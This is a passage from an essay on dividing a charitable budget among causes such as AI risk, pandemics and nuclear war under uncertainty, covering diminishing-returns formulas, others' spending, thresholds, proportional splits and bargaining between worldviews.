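In the row for 0.5, 1/eta is 2, so each share is proportional to the square of the credence. The squares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.285, so AI risk gets 0.16 ÷ 0.285, or 56 per cent. If the community instead split the money 40/25/20/15, the next unit would be worth 0.4 ÷ √40, or 0.063, in AI risk but only 0.15 ÷ √15, or 0.039, in other long-term work. It should therefore move money towards AI risk until the next unit is worth about 0.053 everywhere.

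Below an eta of 1, the formula magnifies differences between causes. AI risk has 2.7 times the credence of other long-term work, but at an eta of 0.375 it gets almost 14 times the money. Above 1, the formula shrinks the differences, and as eta grows the shares approach 25% each. At exactly 1 the shares equal the credences, but only because the stakes are equal and nobody else has spent anything.

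The formula also gives every cause some money as long as eta is above 0, however small its *w*. This happens because the curve gives the first sliver of spending unlimited marginal value, which it never has in a real cause. If the first unit spent on a weak cause does only a modest amount of good, it may be best to give that cause nothing until the stronger ones have received a lot of money.

### When the stakes differ

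If the stakes in AI risk are three times as high as in the other causes, its *w* rises from 0.40 to 1.20, and with logarithmic returns the shares become about 67, 14, 11 and 8. The same change matters more when eta is lower. AI risk would get 92 units at an eta of 0.5 and 45 at an eta of 2.

If the stakes double in pandemics instead, pandemics get 40 units under logarithmic returns and AI risk gets 32. With constant returns, the same change moved the whole budget from AI risk to pandemics. So a community that faces diminishing returns has less reason to fear small errors in its estimates of the stakes, since they move only a modest amount of money.

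Diminishing returns reduce fanaticism, but a cause with large enough stakes can still take nearly the whole budget. The fifth cause from the discussion of fanaticism, with its one-in-a-million chance of doing a million times as much good, took the entire budget under constant returns. Under logarithmic returns it still takes half, because its *w* is 1 and those of the other four add up to 1. Raising the guess about its stakes to a billion would increase its share to 99.9 per cent.

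### Money that others have already spent

The table assumes that every cause starts with no funding. But governments, companies and other donors have already funded some of the work, probably including the best opportunities. The formula then gives the ideal total for each cause from all funders, and the community should try to fill the gap between that total and what others have spent.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, the stakes are equal, and others have already put 60 units into AI risk, 10 into pandemics, 20 into nuclear war and 10 into other long-term work. The community adds its own 100, for a total of 200.

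| | AI risk | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Other long-term work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal total | 80 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Already spent by others | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Community's own share | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

AI risk is still the top priority, in that it has the highest credence and should end up with the most money in total. But the community should spend twice as much on pandemics as on AI risk, because others have neglected pandemics. Its own spending might therefore make pandemics look like its top priority.

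If others had spent 110 units on AI risk instead of 60, the ideal total for AI risk would be 100, less than it already had. The community can't withdraw other people's money, so it should give AI risk nothing and divide its budget about 48/27/25 among the other three.

These results depend on eta as much as the earlier ones did. With the original outside spending of 60/10/20/10 but an eta of 0.375, the community should put about 72 units into AI risk, almost 28 into pandemics, less than 1 into nuclear war and none into other long-term work. When returns fall slowly, 60 units of earlier spending barely reduce the value of the next one. Existing funding for a cause is therefore a good reason to look elsewhere only if returns in that cause fall fairly fast.

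The best split also depends on what the outside money pays for. An AI company might spend heavily on making its products reliable, and perhaps only some of that work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If only half of the 60 units count, the community's best split under logarithmic returns becomes 38/32.5/14/15.5, and AI risk again gets the largest share, by a narrow margin. Which cause gets the most can therefore depend on how much of the outside spending counts, and that is hard to estimate precisely.

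All of this assumes that outside spending is fixed. But a big funder who watches the community might top up whichever cause the community underfunds. The community's money would then, in effect, go to whatever that funder would otherwise have cut.

### Where the curves come from

Nobody has to believe that returns follow such a neat formula. There are, however, two arguments that they often come close.

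The first comes from Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*, which follows an earlier post about a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose researchers think a problem is equally likely to take 1 to 10 units of work, 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds the same amount to their chance of solving it. This makes the returns logarithmic, but only in expectation, because the researchers will either solve the problem or not.

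*Areas of endeavour* extends this to a field with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that their difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost 1 unit each, ten that cost 10 and ten that cost 100, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve ten with their first 10 units, ten more with the next 100 and the last ten with the next 1,000. Here too, each tenfold increase in total spending buys roughly the same benefit.

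Real researchers don't know exactly how hard each problem is, so Cotton-Barratt also considers researchers who know everything and researchers who know nothing. Those who knew everything would start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and returns would again be roughly logarithmic over a central range. Those who knew nothing might work on all the problems at once. In a simple model of this second case, with 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, the value of the next unit of spending fell by a factor of about 4 between 200 and 1,000 units (an eta of about 0.86). Logarithmic returns would give a factor of 5. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of only 1.4 (an eta of about 0.49), compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor over that second range was 1.9, close to logarithmic.

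The slower decline appears because the researchers run out of problems and concentrate on the few that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much outside the model, since more questions usually arise as a field grows. The approximation is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field.

That is a difficulty for AI safety, which may be near its beginning. The assumption that no discovery matters far more than the rest is also questionable there. If one method for controlling advanced AI would matter more than everything else the field could find, the single-problem argument fits better. Returns could still be logarithmic in expectation, but the community couldn't check this by watching for steady progress.

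The second argument starts from the fact that some spending opportunities do more good per unit of money than others. Suppose they follow a *power law*, so that the total amount one can spend at or above a given level of cost-effectiveness is proportional to that level raised to the power −*a*. If a funder takes the best opportunities first, then after spending *E* units, the cost-effectiveness of the next opportunity is proportional to *E*^(−1/*a*). This is the slope in the allocation formula, with eta equal to 1/*a*.

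By this result, eta depends on how much more a funder could spend if it accepted opportunities half as good as the worst ones it currently funds. If its total spending could double, eta is 1. If it could quadruple, eta is 0.5, and if it could grow to a little over six times its current level, eta is 0.375. So eta is low in a field with many mediocre ways to spend money, and high in one where good projects are scarce and the next best are much worse.

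AI safety could plausibly fall on either side of this. A funder who advertises research grants will attract plenty of passable proposals, which suggests a low eta. But if a shortage of very promising ideas limits progress, eta should be higher.

### Estimates of eta

The best-known estimate comes from global health. Favaloro and Berger (2021) explain in *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* how Open Philanthropy sets its cost-effectiveness bar for grants. In that post, Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's funding opportunities as a curve with an eta of 0.375. Expected funding for GiveWell's recommendations had roughly doubled since 2019. On this curve, doubling the funding reduces the value of the next dollar by 23 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under logarithmic returns.

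The curve describes one supply of opportunities, mostly health programmes that hand out goods such as bednets and can expand to new places. GiveWell had previously required opportunities to be about ten times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people. In 2021 it expected to find about $400 million of opportunities that were at least eight times as cost-effective as cash. Open Philanthropy would have predicted roughly that amount if GiveWell had searched the lower range as thoroughly as the higher one. But GiveWell had only recently started searching the lower range, so there was probably more to find, which would make the true curve a little flatter.

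A low eta matters a lot when causes differ greatly in cost-effectiveness. If one cause is ten times as cost-effective as another, spending on it has to grow tenfold to close the gap under logarithmic returns, but about 460-fold with an eta of 0.375. Such a slow decline in returns makes plausible Oehlsen's remark that no funder is big enough to move from malaria to childhood cancer.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for AI safety, or for catastrophic risks in general, in 2021 or since. There are only scattered opinions. Open Philanthropy expected returns in research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic, because such work depends more on people, but it called this a prior assumption. *Diminishing returns*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2016 argument by Michael Dickens that work on existential risk shows no detectable diminishing returns. That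 is weak evidence about today's field, which is far larger, and a real decline could be too small to detect in such noisy data. Some people have guessed that AI safety had increasing returns over its first $100 million or so.

A separate question is how much society should spend on a single cause. Gilson (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones has calculated how much money should move from the AI race to safety research, and that the amounts are very large. Even if they are right, the returns to spending on AI risk might diminish steeply, and the cause could still deserve a great deal of money because the stakes are so high. So a large recommended total can't replace an estimate of eta.

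Not knowing eta may matter less than one would expect in the running example. Suppose eta is really 0.375 but the community assumes 1 and splits its money 40/25/20/15. It still achieves 96 per cent of the expected good of the ideal split, while giving everything to AI risk would achieve 86 per cent. Near the ideal split, the next unit of money does almost the same expected good in every cause, so misplacing a few units loses little of it.

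A spreadsheet by Open Philanthropy shows something similar for moral weights. It divides $2.5 billion a year among four categories of work on health and incomes, using an eta of 0.5 for health in richer countries and 0.375 for everything else. The analysts calculated the best division under each of six sets of moral weights, and how much good each division would do if one of the other sets were correct. Even in the worst mismatch, the division achieved 82 per cent of the attainable good.

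This is reassuring only when the rival views are fairly close together. The weights in the spreadsheet differed by a factor of about six at most, but rival views about the long-term future can differ by far more. If eta is again 0.375 and the community divides its budget 66/19/10/5, but the stakes in pandemics turn out to be ten times as high as it thought, it achieves only about half of what it could have. This community would therefore probably gain more from better estimates of the stakes than from a better estimate of eta, unless it is already fairly sure of the stakes.

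Eta may also differ between causes, and then the ideal shares depend on the size of the budget. Take two causes in which the first unit is equally valuable, with an eta of 1 in one and 0.5 in the other. A budget of 6 units should be split 2 and 4, while a budget of 110 should be split 10 and 100, so the share of the cause with an eta of 1 falls from a third to about a tenth. Open Philanthropy likewise concluded that as its own resources grew, a larger portion should go to GiveWell's charities, where returns fall more slowly. If returns fall faster in AI safety than in pandemic preparedness, for example, a community that becomes richer should give pandemic preparedness a growing share even if its beliefs don't change.

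The figure for a whole cause can obscure differences within it. Rethink Priorities points out that returns diminish within individual interventions too, so a division between causes can become outdated as the best projects run out of room for more resources.

### The Portfolio Builder

Rethink Priorities has turned this kind of reasoning into a free online tool, the Portfolio Builder. It divides a budget among global health, animal welfare and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). For each area, the user sets how much good the first money does and how quickly returns diminish, using the same family of curves as the allocation formula. The user also enters the probabilities that the work succeeds, does nothing or backfires. The tool then searches for the best portfolio under a chosen decision theory, such as maximising expected value or one of several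 risk-averse rules.

With the default settings, maximising expected value usually sends most of the budget to existential risk, and often all of it. Rethink Priorities tested this in a configuration saved in June 2024, which used optimistic assumptions about global health and animals. Its assumptions about how likely existential risk work was to succeed or backfire were pessimistic, but it assumed a very large payoff from success. Existential risk still got the whole budget. With the same inputs and a little aversion to making no difference, the whole budget went to global health and animal welfare.

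Diminishing returns probably didn't spread the budget in the first case because the stakes were so much larger for existential risk. The graph of possible outcomes needed a scale running to 250 billion for existential risk, against 20 million for each of the other areas. No plausible eta can produce a roughly even portfolio when the stakes differ this much. If one cause has a thousand times the *w* of another, the second gets a thousandth as much money under logarithmic returns, and a millionth with an eta of 0.5.

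The rate of diminishing returns becomes very important when the estimates are closer. In another run, the builders counted only the next 120 years, about a trillion years of healthy life, and allowed for a high chance that a project to reduce existential risk would achieve nothing. Existential risk work then prevented the loss of about 25 years of healthy life per $1,000, against 22 for global health, and maximising expected value produced a mixed portfolio. In further runs with optimistic assumptions about animal welfare, changing only how fast its returns fell moved its share from the entire budget to almost nothing.

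The builders chose these inputs to illustrate the tool and didn't vet them closely, so the portfolios are not advice about where to give. The tool also can't directly show how to divide money between AI risk and pandemics, because it groups both under existential risk. Users can enter their own ventures, but the calculation assumes that each one succeeds or fails independently, which may be false for causes so closely related. It also leaves out other people's spending. Rethink Priorities suggests handling this by treating the result as an ideal for the whole community and supporting whatever is underfunded, which is the same subtraction that gave AI risk 20 units and pandemics 40.

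### Thresholds and increasing returns

Everything so far assumes that returns fall from the first unit onwards, but sometimes they rise at first. A half-built vaccine factory makes no vaccine, and a new research field may achieve little until it has enough people to check one another's work. In such cases, concentrating money can be better than spreading it, even for a community that is very unsure which cause is best.

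*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) illustrates the problem with two farmers who have to move a rock that neither can lift alone. The first to arrive achieves nothing, so the second appears to achieve everything. An employer who assumed that the next worker would be as productive as the last would stop hiring after the first. Côté and Steuwer think charity evaluators make the same mistake when they predict the effect of the next dollar from the effect of earlier ones.

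Their main examples are oppressive customs. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for a thousand years, partly because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry while everyone else conformed. Once a large enough minority stopped, the practice ended within a generation. A campaign that had persuaded slightly too few families would have looked like a waste of money. Côté and Steuwer write about charities that fight global poverty, but some work on catastrophic risks may have the same structure. A treaty that restricts dangerous AI or nuclear weapons could do little good until the most important governments joined.

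Suppose a community has 100 units to divide between two causes. Every unit spent on cause A does 1 unit of good. The first 40 units spent on cause B do nothing, but each unit after that does 3 units of good.

| Division | Good done by A | Good done by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 to each | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| All to B | 0 | 180 | 180 |

The even split is the worst of the three. A community that always funds the best next unit will also go wrong, because the first unit in B is worthless and so it never reaches the forty-first. It has to compare whole plans. Everything should go to A if the budget is below 60 units, and to B if it is above 60. A single extra unit can therefore move all the money from A to B, whereas under diminishing returns a slightly larger budget changes the division only slightly.

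If ten donors act separately with 10 units each, none can get B past its threshold alone. Each may sensibly give to A if they expect the others to do the same, but together they will then do 80 units less good than they could. They need a way to commit jointly, such as promising money to B on condition that the promises add up to enough.

This is simple when the threshold is known. Côté and Steuwer mention a water treatment plant, whose builders can estimate its fixed costs quite well. Tipping points in customs and politics are much harder to locate in advance. The *Shapley value* divides the credit in such cases by averaging each contributor's effect over all the orders in which the contributors could have arrived. But using it requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would achieve, and Côté and Steuwer argue that donors rarely know this. They conclude that evaluators should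 admit their methods are worse at picking out the best charities than they would like.

Their objection is strong against extrapolating from past results but weaker against using expected value, because uncertainty about where a threshold lies smooths the curve of expected returns. If the threshold for a treaty is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each extra unit adds one percentage point to the chance of success, so expected returns are constant up to 100. If the threshold could lie in any of several orders of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt's argument about a single problem applies and expected returns are roughly logarithmic. In that case, the allocation formula may be a reasonable guide, even though the treaty will either succeed or fail.

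A threshold is awkward when the community can locate it fairly well. If the community is confident that the treaty needs between 60 and 80 units, the first 60 add almost nothing to the chance of success and the next 20 add nearly all of it. The community should give the treaty either about 80 units or nothing, and any money left over can go to causes where returns diminish from the start.

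## Can a split in proportion to credence be justified?

The allocation formula makes each cause's share equal to the credence in it only in a special case. Many people nevertheless find a proportional split intuitively sensible, and Kaczmarek and colleagues try to build a theory around that intuition. Under the principle they call *Proportionality*, someone with x per cent credence in a moral theory should use x per cent of their resources as that theory recommends.

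In Kaczmarek and colleagues' main example, Torn Up, Jane is giving away her fortune and, after many sleepless nights, is still torn between two moral theories. On one, she should give everything to a programme that treats distant children for parasitic worms, and on the other, to local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money in proportion to her credences, so if she has 60 per cent credence in the first theory, 60 per cent of her fortune should go to deworming. They admit that two features of the case favour splitting: the charities neither help nor hinder each other, and both theories treat the decision as high-stakes compared with the others Jane will face.

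The principle concerns moral theories, so it applies directly to the running example only if each of the four credences is in a worldview that gives top priority to a different cause. A community that is unsure only about facts, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is, would have to extend the principle.

### Proportional shares and expected value

A proportional split sometimes does the most expected good. Under the allocation formula, it does so when returns are logarithmic, the stakes are equal, other funders have spent nothing, and each cause does no good if the view favouring it is wrong. If work on AI risk instead did half as much good on the other three views as on the view that favours it, the best division would be about 54/19/15/12. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that maximising expected choiceworthiness supports proportional shares only by coincidence, and the need for so many conditions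 backs up their claim. A community that roughly meets the conditions can still use its credences as a shortcut without losing much expected good.

Karnofsky's expected-value argument for spreading money needs fewer conditions, but it doesn't lead to proportional shares. He guesses that in a cause such as AI risk, once a funder is giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and money does five times as much good under one of them as under any of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good under each of the other nine, putting the whole budget behind the best worldview does 5 × 2 = 10 units, while an even split does 5 + 9 = 14. If returns diminish smoothly at the same rate, the best split gives about 53 per cent to the best worldview and about 5 per cent to each of the others, which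 does nearly 16 units. These shares depend on the expected good from funding each worldview, and credence in the worldview is only one part of that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher best known for forecasts about AI, reportedly made a wider claim in conversation. If returns are logarithmic in every project, and most of the total impact will come from whichever project turns out to be best, then as a first approximation each project should get a share equal to the credence that it will be the best. If this were true, nobody would have to estimate the stakes.

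A member of the Effective Altruism Forum answered with a counterexample of several projects with the same expected value but very different chances of success. For example, project A might have one chance in 1,000 of succeeding and project B one chance in 10,000, with success in B worth ten times as much. If these ratios hold at every level of funding and expected returns are logarithmic, each project should get half the money. But if either project succeeds, it will almost certainly be the only one that does, and A is ten times as likely as B to be that project. Kokotajlo's rule therefore puts about 91 per cent of the money into A. At that split, the next unit of money would do ten times as much expected good in B as in A.

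The counterexample violates the assumption of equal stakes. A project's expected value is the credence that it is the best times what it would be worth if it were, plus whatever expected value it has from the cases where another project is better. Kokotajlo's claim assumes, in effect, that the second part is small. But the value of the best project can still depend on which project it is, and in the counterexample it would be ten times as high for B as for A.

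The claim is nearly true in some cases. If the projects' values are independent and follow very heavy-tailed distributions that differ only in scale, the project that turns out best is worth about the same on average, whichever one it is. But a community often knows enough to rule this out for its causes. For example, anyone who thinks that a nuclear war would leave survivors to rebuild, and that an AI catastrophe might not, already believes the stakes are unequal.

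### Worldviews that share no scale

If rival worldviews have no common scale of value, multiplying credences by stakes makes no sense, and credence may be the only basis left for dividing resources. Coefficient Giving defends its own approach in roughly this way. It rejects the idea of translating every worldview into a single unit, such as the value of saving a human life today. Some people care most about reciprocity and social bonds among those alive now, while others add up welfare over millions of years, and Coefficient Giving thinks they disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It therefore generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that the result will not maximise impact by any single standard, and says it has no precise formula.

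The missing formula is a gap in the argument. The rule known as "my favourite theory" also uses only credences, but it gives everything to the worldview with the highest credence. An equal split among all the plausible worldviews doesn't need a common scale either.

The best reason to prefer proportional shares to these alternatives is that proportional shares don't depend on how finely people distinguish their theories. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines someone with 1 per cent credence in each of 98 theories on which option A is best and option B worst, and 2 per cent in a theory on which B is best and A worst. The "my favourite theory" rule selects B, although the person is 98 per cent sure that it is the worst option. If A and B were charities, a proportional split would give 98 per cent of the money to A. Other formulas can have a similar problem.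 Suppose each worldview got a share proportional to the square of its credence. If people then started to distinguish two versions of the AI worldview, with 20 per cent credence in each, its total share would fall from 56 to 39 per cent, even though both versions put AI risk first.

It is less clear that the common scale is missing. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think many moral theories can share one, and they point to comparisons that people seem to understand easily. One is that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if they have rights like ours than if they don't. In another example, Laura used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. Both examples appear to compare how wrong an act is on two different moral views.

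Lloyd agrees that these claims make sense but denies that they compare theories. The claim about Laura, for instance, could mean that theft has moved up her list of wrongs, from near fibbing to near assault. That requires comparisons only within each view. Sceptics also have their own examples. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast an absolutist theory, which sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, with a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to see what scale the two could share.

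A common scale thus seems plausible for similar views but doubtful for very different ones. This weakens the case for proportional shares among long-term causes, because many people who disagree about those causes hold similar values. Two people who both want to prevent billions of deaths, but disagree about whether AI or a pandemic is more likely to cause them, can use the number of deaths as a common scale.

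A community could divide its money between worldviews that share no scale in proportion to its credences, then use the allocation formula within each worldview. Suppose the people who prioritise AI risk and those who prioritise pandemics have the same values and disagree only about the facts, while the other two causes each belong to a separate worldview. The shared worldview gets 40 + 25 = 65 units. With equal stakes and an eta of 0.5, about 47 of those should go to AI risk and 18 to pandemics.

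### Agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky also offers an argument from fairness. He imagines that the worldviews belong to different people, whose values would still differ however much they learned and reflected. These people negotiate behind a *veil of ignorance*, before they know how much money each will control. He thinks they might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the others should put some of it into the causes the others care about most, up to some point of diminishing returns.

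Suppose one of ten people will get the whole budget, and that ten times as much money does twice as much good. Let 1 be the good that a tenth of the budget does in a person's favourite cause. Without an agreement, each person has a one in ten chance of getting 2, for an expected value of 0.2. If they agree to share equally, each gets 1 for certain. The person who receives the budget will lose half of what they could have had, but beforehand the agreement is five times better for everyone. With constant returns, that person would get 10 instead of 2 without an agreement. Everyone's expected value would then be 1 with or without the agreement, and only people who dislike risk would have a reason to sign.

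The negotiators in this example agree on equal shares, regardless of credence. Karnofsky doesn't claim that credence should affect the shares. He says that diversification need not mean any specific division, and suggests that the rich person might invest more in neglected areas. To get proportional shares, one could give the AI worldview 40 negotiators out of 100, the pandemic worldview 25, and so on. But that assumes that a worldview's share of the budget should be proportional to the credence in it, which is what needs to be justified.

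The veil could also be thicker, so that the negotiators don't know their own values. Each would have a 40 per cent chance of holding the AI worldview, a 25 per cent chance of holding the pandemic worldview, and so on. They would then want the division that is best on average across the four worldviews. But they can work out that average only if the worldviews share a scale, and maximising it leads back to the allocation formula. So they would choose proportional shares only in the special case where the formula produces them.

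It is also unclear whom an uneven split would wrong. If a worldview is false, nobody has a complaint on its behalf when the cause it most supports gets nothing. Members may well have a fair claim on a budget to which they all contributed, but shares based on those claims would depend on how many members favour each cause or how much they contributed, rather than on credence. In the earlier community of ten, nuclear war had a credence of only 0.22, but four members ranked it first, so an equal say for each member would give it 40 per cent of the budget.

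A proportional split also has to account for money from outside the community. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply their principle to a person's own resources, so on their version the community puts 40 units into AI risk however much others have spent there. If the aim is fairness, it seems odd to ignore other donors' lavish funding of one view. The community could aim for a proportional total instead, but it would have to decide whose spending to count. The rest of the movement, all philanthropists and the whole world probably divide their money in very different ways.

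Some people may find the idea of compromise more convincing than that of fairness. Kaczmarek and colleagues think moral uncertainty calls for a good compromise between theories rather than a good gamble. Lloyd says moral uncertainty is a bit like being pulled in several directions by different parts of oneself. This may describe the experience well, but a community would still need a way to decide how much each pull should count.

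### Matching bets to probabilities

Critics can object that a proportional split repeats a well-known mistake. Imagine a machine that lights one of four lamps each day, with chances of 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent. Someone who always guesses the first lamp will be right 40 per cent of the time, while someone who guesses each lamp in proportion to its chance will be right only 28.5 per cent (0.4² + 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.15² = 0.285). Psychologists call the second strategy *probability matching*, and people often use it even when they know the chances.

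Lloyd cites experiments in which many people split their resources in proportion to the probabilities. He also describes investors who divide their savings evenly among whatever funds their provider offers. They often put four-fifths into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four-fifths into stocks when offered the reverse. Lloyd accepts that such choices look more like biases than rational responses to uncertainty about facts.

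The lamp comparison applies to a budget if each unit spent on the best cause does the same amount of good and every other unit does none. This was true under constant returns and equal stakes, where the proportional split did worse than putting everything into AI risk, by the same 28.5 to 40. If the stakes differ, backing the cause most likely to be best may no longer be the best choice.

The comparison also fails when returns diminish. In the guessing game, the hundredth correct guess is worth as much as the first. If the daily prize instead grew with the logarithm of the amount staked on the winning lamp, players should divide their stakes in proportion to each lamp's chance of winning. The same split gives the fastest long-run growth to a gambler who has to stake everything they own each day, while backing a single lamp will eventually lose everything. But the gambler is a poor model for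 donors, because a donor who backs the wrong cause this year can normally give again next year.

The machine also differs in that it makes a fresh draw every day. As Lloyd points out, a moral theory that is right about one choice is right about every other choice of the same kind. If a community puts all its money into AI risk each year, its doubts are purely moral and the facts stay the same, it will be right every year or never, rather than in 40 per cent of years. This removes one argument for backing the leader, that luck evens out over many bets, but it doesn't provide an argument for splitting. The community might want to avoid being wrong every time, but that is a wish to be sure of making a difference, which Greaves and colleagues have shown can conflict with benevolence.

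Lloyd replies that his intuition in favour of proportional shares survives reflection much better when the uncertainty is moral than when it is empirical. Other people may share this intuition, but it is only modest evidence. Even if it is correct, the objection still applies to a community whose doubts are mostly about facts.

### Expected choiceworthiness in Torn Up

Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a very different answer in Jane's case. Suppose that her two theories do share a scale, and that each theory regards a dollar given to its own favourite charity as five times as choiceworthy as a dollar given to the other. If Jane gives *d* per cent of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, her donation scores

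- 5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d* on the first theory
- *d* + 5(100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d* on the second.

With credences of 60 and 40 per cent, the average is 0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*. Each percentage point Jane moves to deworming adds 0.8, so she should give everything to deworming. The average is then 340, compared with 308 for the proportional split and 260 for giving everything to soup kitchens.

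Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as a point against maximising expected choiceworthiness, because they find the split more plausible than the calculation. Someone who trusts the calculation will draw the opposite conclusion. The calculation does depend heavily on how the two theories' units compare. If a unit on the second theory is worth more than 1.5 units on the first, Jane should give everything to the soup kitchens, and without a common scale nobody can say whether the true figure is above or below 1.5. But with the scale in the example, the split loses about 9 per cent of what Jane could achieve. In the running example with constant returns and equal stakes, it loses about 29 per cent, because each cause does no good according to the other views.

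### Choices that money cannot divide

Some choices cannot be split in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. The bystander has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires the push and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids it. The bystander must either push George or not, so neither option satisfies each theory in proportion. A community faces less dramatic versions of the problem when it must choose a single director for a fund or decide whether to endorse a treaty.

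Lloyd proposes a lottery in which each theory's chance of being followed equals the credence in it. If a community makes many small grants this way, the result is close to a proportional split. In George's case, however, the bystander would have a 10 per cent chance of killing him despite being 90 per cent sure that it is wrong. In the 2025 paper, one co-author finds randomising plausible here, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

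The rule can also go badly wrong when resources are divisible. In Mining Safari, a flood has trapped ten giraffes in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. A rescuer has enough bricks to block one shaft fully, which would save the animals in it and drown the others. If the rescuer blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. If the rescuer partly blocks both, the water washes bricks and other debris into the shafts and kills all the animals.

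The rescuer has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it matters a quarter as much.

| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

(Kaczmarek and colleagues print 16 and 8 for blocking neither, but the survivors they describe add up to 18 and 9. The slip does not affect their argument.)

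Singer's view favours blocking B and Kagan's favours blocking A, so a literal proportional split puts half the bricks in each shaft, which both views rank last. Blocking neither achieves 90 per cent of the best possible result on each view, but a proportional split can't select it, because such a split puts resources only into options that some view ranks first. The rule treats each share of the bricks as if it had a separate effect, when the outcome depends on where all of them go.

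Long-term causes can have a milder version of this problem. In the earlier table of rankings, pandemics came first or second on every worldview, while AI risk came last on worldviews that together held 60 per cent of the credence. The proportional split still gives AI risk 40 units and pandemics 25, because it counts only first places. Kaczmarek and colleagues try to fix this by letting the theories bargain for something better than the proportional split.

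### Leaving out the stakes

Lloyd also discusses the objection that proportional shares don't change with the stakes. Suppose people move their credence from one moral theory to another that gives the same rankings but treats every difference as a hundred times more important. The shares stay the same. In the running example, if the stakes in pandemics rose a hundredfold, pandemics should get about 97 units under logarithmic returns, but a proportional split would still give them 25. Lloyd's preferred reply is that comparisons of this kind between moral theories are meaningless, so there is no difference in stakes for the shares to reflect.

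That reply doesn't help when the stakes rise because of a discovery about the world. Suppose researchers find a way to make vaccines that saves a hundred times as many lives per dollar. A life counts the same before and after the discovery, so we can compare the stakes. The news might persuade some people that preventing pandemics is the best cause, and the shares would then move a little. But people who already thought so would have no reason to raise their credence, and the shares would not reflect how much more the cause could now achieve.

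Leaving out the stakes does protect a community from fanaticism. The fifth cause, with its one-in-a-million chance of being worthwhile, would get only a ten-thousandth of a unit, however large its claimed benefit. This is an advantage for a community that trusts its credences much more than its estimates of the stakes. But the split ignores well-supported estimates along with wild guesses, so the community would lose most of the benefit of the new vaccines.

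## What would worldviews agree to if they bargained?

A proportional split gives no money to an option that comes a close second on every worldview. People who disagree often avoid this kind of waste by negotiating, and several philosophers have asked whether a person or community torn between worldviews could do the same. They imagine that each worldview has a representative who wants as much as possible of whatever is valuable according to that worldview, and ask what the representatives would agree to. Like the proportional split, this method suits doubts about values rather than facts.

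### The Nash bargaining solution

Most of this work relies on a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The rule starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point.

Suppose deal A gives each of two parties a gain of 4, and deal B gives one party 2 and the other 7. The rule selects A because its product is larger (16 versus 14), even though B has the larger sum (9 versus 8). *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes experiments on combining different groups' preferences, in which people strongly preferred the results of the product to those of the sum. This is some evidence that the rule matches ordinary ideas of a fair compromise, at least between people.

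Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- *Scale invariance*: changing the units or the zero point in which one party measures value does not change the deal.
- *Pareto optimality*: no other available deal is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- *Symmetry*: parties in identical positions do equally well.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

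Critics have mostly questioned the last axiom. If someone's best possible result is ruled out, that person might reasonably settle for less, even if nobody expected that result. Other bargaining rules replace this axiom and lead to different deals.

The rule needs no common scale because it is scale invariant. If one representative multiplies all of their worldview's values by ten, the product for every deal becomes ten times as large, so the same deal still comes first. Nobody can gain influence by insisting that everything matters a hundred times more than other people think, which removes the usual route to fanaticism. However, each representative must be able to say how much better one deal is than another by their own worldview's standards, not just rank the deals.

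### Two ways to make credence count

Nash's original rule gives all parties equal power, so a worldview with 15 per cent credence would count as much as one with 40 per cent. The two main proposals deal with this differently.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as bargaining weights, raising each worldview's gain to the power of its credence before multiplying the gains together. Maximising this product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. In the running example, if returns are constant, each view values only its own cause, and the disagreement point is spending nothing, the best deal is 40/25/20/15. The allocation formula gave the same shares when returns to spending were logarithmic. Here the logarithm comes from the bargaining rule, so the budget spreads out even if returns never diminish.

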